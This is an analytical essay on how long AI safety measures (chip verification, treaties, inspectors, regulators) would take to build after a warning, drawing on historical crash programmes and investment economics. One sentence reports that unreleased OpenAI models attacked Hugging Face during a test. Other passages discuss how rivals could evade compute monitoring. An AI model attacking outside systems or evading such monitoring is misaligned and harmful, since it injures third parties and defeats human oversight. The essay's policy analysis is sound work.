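On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS. She forecast that a blood test would be widely available in about six months and that a vaccine would be "ready for testing in about two years" (text of her statement in McGinnis, 1984, *Letter from Dr J M McGinnis to Colleague*).

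The FDA licensed the first blood test for HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, in March 1985, a little over ten months later. As of late 2026, no regulator had approved an HIV vaccine.

Heckler forecast a vaccine ready for testing, and she was off by only about 16 months, since the first American volunteers received a trial vaccine in 1987. People often remember her as having promised a finished vaccine, and the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words* summarises her forecast as a vaccine "produced within two years". The optimistic part was the assumption that testing would soon lead to a product. The science journalist Judith Randal doubted the forecast at the time, as MIT Technology Review recalled.

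The blood test and the vaccine were for the same disease, had the same government's backing and became urgent on the same day. *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), a briefing paper issued with the announcement, promised a "massive effort" by public agencies and industry to produce the vaccine. Work on the test went much faster because it only had to detect antibodies, which laboratories already knew how to do for other infections, whereas nobody knew how to make a person immune to HIV. Most people recover from Covid-19, so scientists in 2020 knew that the immune system could clear the virus and had a response to imitate. Almost nobody's immune system clears HIV, because the virus persists in the DNA of human cells and mutates quickly enough to escape most antibodies.

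Funders spent more than $800 million a year on HIV vaccine research for much of the 2000s and 2010s. Large trials of several designs failed. The best result came from a trial in Thailand in 2009, where a vaccine cut infections by about 31%, but a later trial of a similar vaccine in South Africa found no benefit.

In the arithmetic for Warp Speed, backing six candidates instead of one raised the chance of at least one success from 33% to 91%. If each had only a 2% chance, backing six would raise it to about 11%. Even 11% is too high for HIV vaccines, because they tend to fail for the same reasons, so their chances are not independent. Backing several candidates works well when at least some of the approaches are good.

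The research did help elsewhere. The HIV trial network tested Covid-19 vaccines, and HIV researchers helped develop the techniques for studying viral proteins that the stabilised spike relied on. Drug treatment for HIV moved quickly once researchers had a lead. In early 1985, government and company scientists found that AZT, a failed cancer drug from 1964, blocked the virus, and the FDA approved it in March 1987.

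### The War on Cancer

In 1970 Congress passed a resolution calling for the conquest of cancer by 1976, the country's bicentennial. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and the National Cancer Institute's annual budget rose from $233 million that year to $815 million in 1977. The biologist Sol Spiegelman had warned that an all-out effort would be like trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

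Cancer was not conquered by 1976, and the age-adjusted US death rate from it kept rising until 1991. The death rate is an unfair measure of the research, because past smoking caused much of the rise and people quitting caused much of the later fall. But scientists in 1971 did not know what made a cell cancerous, and no amount of funding could guarantee that they would find out by a set date.

Imatinib, a leukaemia drug, took much longer to discover than to develop. In 1960 researchers in Philadelphia noticed an abnormal chromosome in the cells of patients with one type of leukaemia. It took others until the 1980s to show that this chromosome produces a faulty enzyme that drives the disease, and chemists then had to find a drug that blocked the enzyme. The first patients took the drug in June 1998, 38 years after the chromosome was noticed, and the FDA approved it 35 months later, in May 2001.

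Some crash programmes fail for reasons largely unrelated to science. The Congressional Research Service notes that people generally regard the federal energy research of the 1970s, which followed two oil crises, as less successful than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon landings. One reason is that the government was the customer for bombs and rockets, whereas new fuels had to compete with oil. When oil prices fell in the 1980s, Congress closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which it had created in 1980 to pay for substitutes for oil. Warp Speed avoided this problem by promising to buy vaccine doses.

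### What money bought

| Programme | What people knew at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, from January 1942 | how a bomb could work and roughly how much uranium it might need | tested bomb after 42 months |
| Operation Warp Speed, from May 2020 | which protein to copy and how to deliver it; two mRNA vaccines already in human trials | first authorisation after 7 months |
| HIV blood test, from April 1984 | the virus, and how to detect antibodies | licensed test after 10 months |
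| HIV vaccine, from April 1984 | the virus, but no example of natural immunity to copy | none after 42 years |
| War on Cancer, from December 1971 | some useful drugs, little about causes | better treatments, no general cure after 55 years |

In these five cases, money and urgency greatly shortened manufacturing and let managers try several approaches at once. They shortened discovery much less, because it depended on ideas nobody had yet had and so mostly had to proceed one step at a time. Five cases cannot prove a rule, and the two successes are famous because they succeeded.

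Among AI safety measures, sensors for data centres are mostly a manufacturing task, so governments could pay several firms to design competing versions. Installing them could run into the same shortages of parts and technicians as the vaccine effort did. Much of alignment research, by contrast, is still discovery.

### The objection that fission was new

The best objection to this reading is that the science behind the Manhattan Project was also new. Roosevelt approved work towards a bomb only three years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment. If a crash programme could turn a three-year-old discovery into a weapon, perhaps one could also turn a young field like alignment into working safety measures.

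The Manhattan Project began with large gaps in its knowledge. When Groves took over, Seaborg's team had made only a microscopic sample of pure plutonium, and nobody had run a reactor. Estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed had risen from Frisch and Peierls's one kilogram to the MAUD Committee's ten, and in 1943 Los Alamos warned that the project needed three times as much material as earlier estimates had indicated.

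Implosion is the strongest single example in support of the objection. In this method, explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Few Los Alamos scientists had studied it closely when the laboratory gave up on the plutonium gun and reorganised around implosion under extreme time pressure. The Trinity test used the method successfully on 16 July 1945, one day short of a year after the laboratory had abandoned the gun design.

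But fission was a new discovery in a field with well-tested theory. Once physicists knew that uranium could split, they could use existing equations to calculate how much energy it would release and estimate how large a lump would explode. Their estimates were often wrong by a factor of ten, but engineers could use them to decide what to measure next. The implosion team also got quick feedback because it could fire explosives around ordinary metal and see how evenly the metal collapsed, whereas an HIV vaccine trial takes several years to produce one result.

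Fermi split uranium in his laboratory in Rome in 1934 without recognising what he had done, and physicists took another four years to understand the result. A government that had launched a bomb programme in 1935 would not have known what to build. Counting the Manhattan Project's lead time from 1942 leaves out the discovery of fission, the step that more money would have sped up least.

Other countries' bomb programmes also suggest that knowledge was not the slowest part after 1942. Spies gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and Stalin ordered a crash programme that August, but the first Soviet test still took four years. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947, with scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and needed almost six years. The Americans had started with much less information and finished in 42 months, mainly because they had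 the factories, the electricity and the money. Germany, where fission was discovered, was little nearer a bomb in 1945 than when the war began, according to Gosling.

A field's youth therefore matters less than whether its researchers can say what they are trying to build. By late 1942 physicists could describe the task in terms of kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium and how fast the pieces had to come together. Alignment researchers can write a similar specification for some faults, such as sycophancy, but not for a system much more capable than the people checking it. A crash programme that began after a warning would first have to work out that specification.

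## Adding the lead times together and comparing them with the warning interval

Nobody can schedule alignment research until researchers can say what they are trying to build. Most of the other measures have estimated lead times, and adding them up shows roughly when a government that started after a warning would have safety measures it could rely on.

### Starting from nothing

The most demanding goal is an agreement between rival countries that monitors inside AI chips can verify. If nobody has prepared for it, the hardware work has to go in this order:

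1. Governments decide to act, which might take six months to a year.
2. Chip firms develop a secure mechanism, which CNAS expects to take 18 months to four years.
3. Owners replace most of their old chips, which takes about four more years.

That adds up to between six and nine years from the warning. The decision lag is the least certain of these figures. By early December 2026, more than four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the US government still had no binding rule on training, so a decision lag of six months would be quick.

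The hardware figures could be too high. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecaster's review of the CNAS estimates, subtracts about a year from the time needed for the strongest version because engineers have made some progress since 2024, though it describes the size of this reduction as very unclear. If computing power keeps growing quickly, accepting 80% coverage would shorten chip replacement to about two years and the whole path to between four and seven years.

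Other work can go on at the same time, as the table shows.

| Work | Time after the decision | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a secure chip mechanism | 1.5 to 4 years | money and a specification |
| Replace most old chips | about 4 more years | the mechanism being in production |
| Fit secure processors to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | access to data centres |
| Negotiate a treaty and bring it into force | 1.75 years (New START) to 4.8 years (median) | a willing rival, and knowing what the monitors can measure |
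| Set up a regulator and bring a first case | about 2 years | a law |
| Hire and fully train an inspector | about 2.25 years | money for the post |

Hiring and rule-writing take less time than the hardware, so they add nothing to the total if they start on the day of the decision. At the median pace, the treaty would enter into force 5.3 to 5.8 years after the warning, only a little before the fastest hardware would be ready. Doubling the spending on chips would therefore save only limited time, because the treaty would soon become the last step to finish.

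Development and negotiation could also happen one after the other, because diplomats might refuse to bargain over limits until they have seen a monitor that works. If a median-length negotiation began only after development, the total would be roughly seven to ten years.

### Starting prepared

Suppose that most chips already carry a dormant mechanism, that officials from both countries have a draft text, and that trained inspectors are already employed. If the governments take six months to decide and start inspections seven months after signing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty, the system is working 13 months after the warning.

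The estimate of about a year is optimistic, mainly because it leaves no time for bargaining. Adding even the 11 months that negotiating New START took would bring the total to about two years. The governments might also never sign, or might sign but not ratify, as happened with the Comprehensive Test Ban.

Preparation also has to be nearly complete. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) rates whether governments could use particular capabilities, such as containing a model already in use, quickly enough in a range of imagined crises. In the vast majority of cases, the raters judged that a government could not do so without preparing. Biological and cyber crises looked somewhat better, because existing institutions could handle part of the response. Some crises involving loss of control over AI required 12 of the 13 capabilities rated,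 with no substitutes. If each of 12 capabilities independently had a 95% chance of being ready, all 12 would be ready only 54% of the time. The study is a small pilot that covered 13 of a planned 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings behind each judgement.

### Dates that might mark the end of the interval

Informed people disagree by more than 20 years about when the most powerful AI systems will arrive. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. They define this milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Three months earlier, their medians had been late 2029 and early 2032. The project has since moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

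OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. OpenAI says the system would work under human supervision, and Fortune (2026) adds that the system could set its own research questions.

At the other end, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050. The definition is demanding because the AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

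If the warning had come in early December 2026, the hardware path would end between late 2032 and late 2035. That is years after OpenAI's target and both automated-coder dates, but well over a decade before the panel's median.

None of these dates gives the length of the warning interval, because they count from today and the interval begins with a warning, which might come next month, in 2029, or never. The dates also come with caveats. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, the panel's 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and OpenAI's date is a company target.

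The dangers may also come before or after the milestones. A model might help attackers shut down a power grid long before it could replace every programmer, while an automated coder could exist for some time without causing a disaster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economist's model of rivalry between two AI powers, borrows an AI Futures scenario in which AI takes 18 months to get from automated coder to surpassing human scientists in every field. Progress speeds up, so the first half takes about 15 months and the second half three. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the risk of catastrophe falls in those last three months. A warning at the halfway point would leave only those three months, too little time for anything on either timeline. Gan presents these figures as scenario inputs, not estimates.

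Some measures may have to be ready before the danger arrives. In *The Closing Window*, written for MIRI, Barnett (2026) points out that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run a copy of it. The best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. A system for preventing dangerous training therefore has to be working before anyone trains the first dangerous model, even if nobody misuses that model for years. Barnett doubts that people would recognise when that point had been reached.

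### The odds of finishing in time

Although nobody knows the interval, a simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on it. Assume that after a warning the danger is equally likely to arrive in any year, provided it has not arrived already. The interval then follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution. If *m* is the average interval and *t* is the time from the warning until the measure works, including the decision lag, then

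*chance of being ready in time = e^(−t ÷ m)*

where *e* is about 2.718. With an average interval of five years, a government that needs six years is ready in time with probability e^(−1.2), or 30%. A government that needs one year is ready with probability e^(−0.2), or 82%.

| Average interval | Needs 9 years | Needs 6 years | Needs 2 years | Needs 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1% | 5% | 37% | 61% |
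| 5 years | 17% | 30% | 67% | 82% |
| 20 years | 64% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

In an exponential distribution the median is about 70% of the average, so a five-year average means an even chance that the danger arrives within three and a half years. Lifland's median for an automated coder is also three and a half years after December 2026. Kokotajlo's date is closer to the two-year row. The expert panel's 2050 would imply an average of more than 30 years, which would make waiting look better than it does in any row of the table.

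Cutting the time a government needs from six years to one raises its chance of being ready in time by 56 percentage points if the warning interval averages two years, 52 if it averages five and 21 if it averages 20. The gain peaks at about 58 points, when the average is just under three years. Preparation helps much less if the interval is very short. If it averages three months, a government that needs a year would be ready less than 2% of the time. Someone who thought averages of two, five and 20 years were equally likely would put the chance of being ready at 36% for a government that needs six years and 79% for one that needs one year.

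The chance of finishing in time also depends on the shape of the distribution. The exponential form allows for many very long intervals, which gives slow projects a better chance of finishing in time. If every interval fell between four and six years, the average would still be five, but a six-year project would always be late and a one-year project would always be on time.

### Buying time with a pause

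The best objection to this arithmetic is that governments could lengthen the interval by slowing AI development after a warning. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, describes the United States and China delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". In the scenario, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029 and pause at the frontier in 2035, which leaves six years to build verification, about as long as the fast version of the hardware path takes.

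Gan's model gives a reason to doubt that a pause would hold for that long. In Gan's example, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI but keep buying chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. One that resumed two years into the pause would need only 5.7 months, because it would have far more chips. As the catch-up time shrinks, the leader has less time to notice and respond, so deterring cheating takes closer monitoring. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and monitoring then costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

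If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, there would be no basis for an agreement. The exact figures depend on assumptions about what each country values, but cheaper monitoring would plausibly allow a longer agreement as long as chip production continues. Investing early in cheap monitoring would therefore also help a pause last. In the five-year row of the table, a pause of 18.9 months that completely held back the danger would raise the odds that a six-year project finishes in time from 30% to 41%, and a pause of 31.8 months would raise them to 51%.

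A warning might not produce a pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would hurt every competitor equally, whoever caused it. In such a race, a warning that makes the disaster look worse makes leading and following look worse by the same amount, so the reason to race is unchanged. If each competitor believes its own system is safer than its rival's, the warning makes them all hurry, which would shorten the warning interval. The result depends heavily on the winner-takes-all assumption, and it changes if governments respond by making companies liable for the harm they cause.

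### Settling for crude measures

Another objection is that nobody needs the best hardware in an emergency. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a sequence that begins with giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. If the inspectors can't be sure what some chips are doing, the owner switches those chips off and the inspectors keep checking that they stay off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) mentions the more drastic options of stopping chip production or destroying existing chips.

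With the retrofits in the first table, a working system would be ready 1.5 to 4 years after the warning, including the decision lag. If the warning interval averages five years, the odds of being ready in time would be between 74% and 45%, much better than 30%. These odds apply only if the rival lets the engineers in, and a treaty at the median pace would again push the total past five years. CNAS suggests starting without a treaty by sending firmware updates to exported chips that tie them to an early form of operating licence. That would reach American chips abroad, but not a rival's own.

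Crude measures stop useful work along with dangerous work. Switching off a data centre, for example, also shuts down the chatbots, coding tools and medical software running there, so governments would probably wait for a very convincing warning before doing it.

Delay also makes these measures less effective. Better training methods keep cutting the number of chips a dangerous run needs. Barnett cites estimates of up to a 60-fold reduction a year, and at that rate a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need under 2,000 a year from now. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors can still guard small sites they know about, but that finding hidden ones eventually becomes intractable. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in training methods and the release of a dangerous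 model. A government that waits may therefore need longer to put these measures in place than if it had started earlier.

### Letting AI do the building

AI might also shorten the lead times. If it made developing a chip mechanism ten times faster, that step would take two to five months, but the hardware path would still take about five years because governments would have to decide and owners would have to replace their chips. With an average interval of five years, the fast version's chance of being ready in time would rise from 30% to 39%. If the same tools also halved the average interval, that chance would fall to 16%, while a government that needed only one year would still have a 67% chance.

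AI could help more with inspection than with manufacturing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system that both governments trusted could examine a rival's model and report only whether it broke the rules, so the host would not have to show its secrets to foreign inspectors. They caution that this depends on the technology developing favourably. Both governments would need good evidence that the AI inspector was honest, and producing that evidence is a problem for alignment research.

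## When it pays to prepare before the risk is clear

A government that needs one year after a warning to finish its safety measures, instead of six, is much more likely to be ready in time, but the danger it prepared for might never come. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when to commit money while the outcome is still uncertain. Their best-known results favour waiting, but rest on some assumptions that do not hold for AI safety measures.

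### What an open choice is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of wild land. Suppose a government can dam a valley now or in ten years. There is an 80% chance that the valley is ordinary and the dam brings a net gain of 50, and a 20% chance that the valley holds something precious, such as a rare species, and the dam brings a net loss of 100. Building now gains 20 on average, so a simple cost-benefit analysis favours it. But suppose that in ten years biologists will know whether the valley is ordinary, and that the delay cuts the gain in an ordinary valley to 40. A government that waits will build only if the valley is ordinary, for an average gain of 32.

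Waiting is better because the government can still build a dam later but cannot restore a flooded valley. Economists call the benefit of learning before an irreversible step *quasi-option value*. In this example it is 20, the average loss that the government avoids, while the delay costs 8. In 1974 the French economist Claude Henry described the same "irreversibility effect" and showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will take irreversible steps too often.

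Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. In one example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one product a year forever. The product sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At a 10% interest rate, building today is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, so the company should wait even though building today would be profitable on average. Ben Bernanke's 1980 paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that a company should invest only when the cost of deferring the project exceeds the expected value of what it would learn by waiting.

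Dixit and Pindyck's example supports delaying AI safety measures only in part. As with their factory, nobody could resell a half-built inspection system, and governments will know more about the risk in a few years. But the company in the example can build its factory instantly, so it loses only one year's sales by waiting, whereas safety measures take time to build.

### Wasted money and permanent harm

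A government that builds too many safety measures cannot recover the money it spent on unneeded monitors and inspectors. One that builds too few may face a dangerous model that it cannot recall, or an attack that has already killed people. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that both the costs of a policy and the benefits at stake can be irreversible. Fishing fleets are a standard example of irreversible costs, because the boats have almost no other use.

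Delaying safety measures can avoid wasting money, but the possibility of permanent harm is a reason to build them sooner or to delay the dangerous activity. Climate policy involves the same conflict, because a country that replaces its power stations too early cannot recover the money it spent, while one that replaces them too late cannot easily remove the extra carbon dioxide it emitted.

Preparing early can waste at most the cost of the measures, while a severe AI disaster could do many times more harm. But if the probability of such a disaster is tiny, preparing may still not be worth the cost, and the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate that probability.

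### When building takes years

In "Investment Lags" (1996), the economists Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange changed the standard model so that a project takes time to complete. If a company waits for good news before it starts building, it misses the profits it could have made during construction. A company can also limit its losses by abandoning a project that goes badly. More uncertainty makes very high profits more likely without making the worst loss much worse, so when the lag is long enough, more uncertainty can lead a company to invest sooner.

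This reversal has limits. *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship*, which uses a modified version of their model, reports that uncertainty discourages investment when the lag is short. When the lag is long, uncertainty encourages investment up to a point and discourages it beyond that.

Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, worked out a case based on electricity companies. Demand grows by an average of 350 megawatts a year, but unpredictably. A kilowatt of unused capacity costs the company $100 a year, and a kilowatt of shortage costs $250. A large increase in uncertainty about demand delays the start of the next plant by about a year if a plant takes one year to build, but makes the company start slightly earlier if it takes eight.

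A company that could build instantly would never run short for long, so it would worry only about idle plants. With an eight-year wait, it also has to worry about a shortage it cannot fix quickly. When Bar-Ilan and colleagues doubled the cost of a shortage to $500, the company started building roughly ten months sooner.

In the eight-year case, uncertainty brings the start forward only a little, so a long lead time alone does not justify building everything early. But a long lead time does remove most of the reason that uncertainty normally gives for waiting. The harm from being unprepared then matters more, and for AI that harm could be far greater than the harm from a power shortage.

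Sometimes waiting provides no new information. Crouzet and Eberly point out that a drug company cannot learn whether a drug works until it pays for trials. They show that uncertainty can increase investment in such cases, because the company can stop if the early results are bad. Much of the work on AI safety is similar. For example, governments could test a power meter fairly cheaply to find out whether it can expose cheating at a data centre, but they would not learn this by waiting for a disaster.

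### A worked example

Suppose a full set of safety measures costs 100 units. There is a 20% chance that a severe danger will arrive, and a warning will come first. If the measures are not ready when the danger arrives, society loses 1,000 units.

If the government could build everything the day after the warning, it should wait, as the standard theory suggests. It would pay 100 in one case out of five, an average of 20.

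Now add lead times. With an average warning interval of five years, a government that needs six years has a 30% chance of being ready, and one that needs a year has an 82% chance, as the previous section calculated. The government has three choices:

- **Build everything now.** This costs 100 whether or not the danger comes.
- **Wait for the warning.** The average cost is 0.2 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 1,000) = 146.
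- **Start the slow parts now.** The government spends 15 on the work with the longest lead times, such as designing a chip mechanism, and the other 85 only after a warning. The average cost is 15 + 0.2 × (0.82 × 85 + 0.18 × 1,000), or about 65.

These sums count the later spending only when the government finishes in time. If it pays in full even when it finishes late, the averages rise to 160 for waiting and 68 for starting the slow parts early. Either way, spending 15 early prevents an average of 104 in losses (0.2 × 0.52 × 1,000).

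The table repeats the calculation for other chances of danger, and for a smaller loss.

| Chance of danger | Loss if unprotected | Wait for a warning | Start slow parts now | Build everything now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 15 | 20 | 100 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 37 | 27 | 100 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 146 | 65 | 100 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 292 | 115 | 100 |
| 5% | 300 | 12 | 21 | 100 |

With a loss of 1,000, starting the slow parts is cheapest when the chance of danger is between about 3% and 34%. Below that range waiting is cheapest, and above it building everything is. With a 5% chance and a loss of 300, waiting costs 12 and starting the slow parts costs 21. Someone who thinks the danger is both unlikely and fairly modest can therefore consistently prefer to wait. Thinking it unlikely is not enough, because with a 5% chance and a loss of 1,000, starting the slow parts is still cheaper.

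The example leaves out discounting, which would make later costs count for less and so somewhat favour waiting. It also assumes that the early work is done before the warning or the danger comes. If a fifth of dangers came too soon for the early work to help, the average cost of starting the slow parts would rise from 65 to about 84. Assuming that early work finishes in time most favours the option of building everything now, because that takes the longest.

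The assumption that a warning always comes matters even more. If more than about 23% of dangers arrived without one, building everything now would be cheapest, because under the other two plans the government finishes the measures only after a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares believe something close to this, which explains why they can agree with the people who want to prepare about lead times but disagree about what to do.

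### Economists on how fast to adopt AI

Economists who model AI policy mostly study how fast society should use AI, not how early it should build safety measures. By "delay" they mean delaying the technology, whereas people who want to wait for a warning would delay the rules.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be harmful, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. As an example, they suggest that schools might not be able to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students. A sector should adopt the technology when

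*gain this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × what society would then lose*

Each year without harm makes a disaster look less likely. Suppose a new technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and that any harm would take an average of five years to appear. After five years without harm, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8%, and after ten years to about 3%. The best plan is therefore usually to adopt slowly at first, beginning in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and speed up later.

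Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the possible damage is large. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, and a short delay loses little compared with the large benefits that will still be there afterwards. Companies adopt too quickly when other people bear part of the harm. A single rule for all sectors usually cannot fix this completely, but governments can improve matters by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. Acemoglu and Lensman caution that these results depend on their model's assumptions.

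One of those assumptions is that society learns about the danger simply as time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms appear only when people use AI, and appear sooner the more people use it. That change can reverse the advice.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and there is a 25% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. If everyone adopts it at once, the average net gain in the first period is zero, and by the second period society knows whether AI is harmful. If people can then stop using it, they keep the benefit in the 75% of cases where it is harmless, for an average gain of 0.75. If they cannot stop, the 25% chance of a net loss of 3 cancels that gain. In that case, letting only half the economy adopt AI in the first period works better, with an average gain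 of about 0.19.

Gans's assumption fits the harms he mainly has in mind, such as misinformation and lost jobs, which are hard to study in a laboratory. It fits catastrophic risks less well, because society should not have to suffer a catastrophe to learn about it. Developers can also learn about some severe risks before release, as OpenAI did when unreleased models attacked Hugging Face during a test. Still, Gans's result gives people who want AI to spread quickly a reason to support preparation. If a government can reliably withdraw a harmful system, it has less reason to slow the adoption of new ones.

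In 2023, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked whether people should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. As Acemoglu and Lensman summarise it, the answer depends on how cautious people are and on whether there is a limit to how much extra income can improve their lives. If extra income soon stops mattering much to people who are already rich, even a small chance of extinction outweighs the benefits of faster growth.

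Jones's 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million value that US agencies place on preventing one death. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of economic output per head. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk from AI could be justified even for people who care only about those alive today. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, about 30,000 times the budget of CAISI, the government's AI testing body.

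Jones's figure shows how much a solution would be worth, but it doesn't show that more money would produce one. Extra funding might achieve little while nobody knows what to build, as with HIV vaccines. The calculation better supports the cheap, well-understood preparations, most of which cost millions of dollars, not hundreds of billions.

### Preparations that are useful anyway

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, the think tank that wants a larger CAISI, proposed 23 measures to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. It considers the risks uncertain but serious enough to justify some action. It chose measures that:

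1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, or speed it up
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risk proves small
4. do not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
5. do not create a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies

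The third criterion can change the result of the worked example. Suppose the early work costs 15 but brings 10 in other benefits, for a net cost of 5. With a 5% chance of danger and a loss of 300, starting the slow parts now would cost about 11, slightly less than the 12 for waiting. Preparation can therefore make sense even to someone who thinks the danger is unlikely and fairly modest, provided the work is useful for something else.

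The measures in this table differ a good deal in that respect.

| Preparation | Use if severe AI risk proves small |
|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws in widely used software | stops ordinary hackers |
| Early-warning system for new germs | detects natural outbreaks |
| Location checks on exported chips | catches smugglers |
| Government staff who can test AI models | help agencies choose and use AI |
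| Data centre built to resist foreign spies | protects government and company secrets |
| Devices for checking a rival's AI training | limited, unless companies use them to prove claims to each other |
| Draft agreement on limits to training | almost none, but it costs very little |

The Institute for Progress estimates that the germ warning system would cost $80 million a year. The system would test samples from travellers, sewage and clinics for unfamiliar genetic material. The institute also cites an estimate from the research organisation RAND that a small secure data centre would cost $37 million to $50 million and a full-sized one $277 million to $345 million.

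Verification devices have fewer everyday uses, so companies have less reason to pay for them. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology. The think tank proposes a partnership between CAISI and industry that would lend researchers expensive chips, offer prizes, and build one data centre that outsiders could fully check. In one contest, teams would make mock agreements about how to use their computers and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching another team cheating. The contest would be a cheap way to find weak points that waiting would not reveal, before a treaty depends on the devices.

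Some of the 23 measures are harder to justify as preparation. The Institute for Progress wants tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking machines to China, partly to lengthen America's lead, which it puts at about eight months. A longer lead could give the United States time to slow down safely, but it could also make China less willing to negotiate, and American companies might use the extra months to go faster. Export controls fail the test of costing little if the risk proves small, at least for anyone who values trade with China, although supporters would defend them on other grounds.

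Waiting for a disaster before acting also carries a political risk. The think tank expects that the public would then demand quick action and that politicians might choose a crude response. A ban on data centres is plausible, since 14 states are considering a moratorium and New York has paused permits for the largest ones. Such a ban would also block useful AI, including tools that help defenders.

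### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a particular step if a particular thing happens. For example, OpenAI's preparedness framework required stronger safeguards once the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies from the United States and China promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk.

The Institute for Progress suggests a similar rule for "pacing", a word AI company employees used in their July 2026 letter. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and at what level. If a company crossed that level, the government would encourage it to move chips and researchers to safety work or to new uses for existing AI. Under this rule, AI could still improve faster than it does today.

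People who disagree about the risk can agree on such a rule. Those who think AI will never reach the threshold expect the promise to require nothing of them, and those who think AI will reach it next year expect the promise to take effect soon.

If-then commitments can also shorten the decision lag, which matters most when the warning interval is short. For a government that has finished every preparation and only has to decide, cutting the lag from six months to one month raises the chance of acting in time from 90% to 98% if the interval averages five years, and from 37% to 85% if it averages six months.

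Choosing the threshold is difficult because people can measure the same progress and get different answers. According to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had moved AI onto a faster trend, while tests by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no acceleration as of August 2026. If a commitment had been set to take effect when AI progress sped up, people would have argued about whether it applied instead of acting on it. Thresholds based on a specific ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help, leave less room for dispute, but they cover only dangers that somebody has thought of.

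Promises are also easy to change. OpenAI, for example, can rewrite its own framework. The think tank does not ask anyone to commit to its guidelines yet, and says nobody has to follow them exactly because the main benefit comes from planning together. Planning would save some time after a warning, but the government would still have to decide whether to act. Only a law or a binding contract would settle most of that decision in advance, and legislators rarely want to bind themselves before they see the danger.

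### What preparation can cost

Preparations go out of date. In the worked example, suppose the government has to redo its early work from time to time and pays 15 each time. Even with six payments, the average total would be about 140, slightly less than the 146 for waiting. With four payments it would be about 110, which is more than the 100 for building everything at the start, but a complete system would need updating too. Ord's point about nearsightedness applies here, since the earlier somebody does specialist work, the more likely they are to prepare for the wrong kind of AI. Governments can limit the waste by paying first for things that last, such as records of who owns which chips, and by testing devices on a small scale before buying millions.

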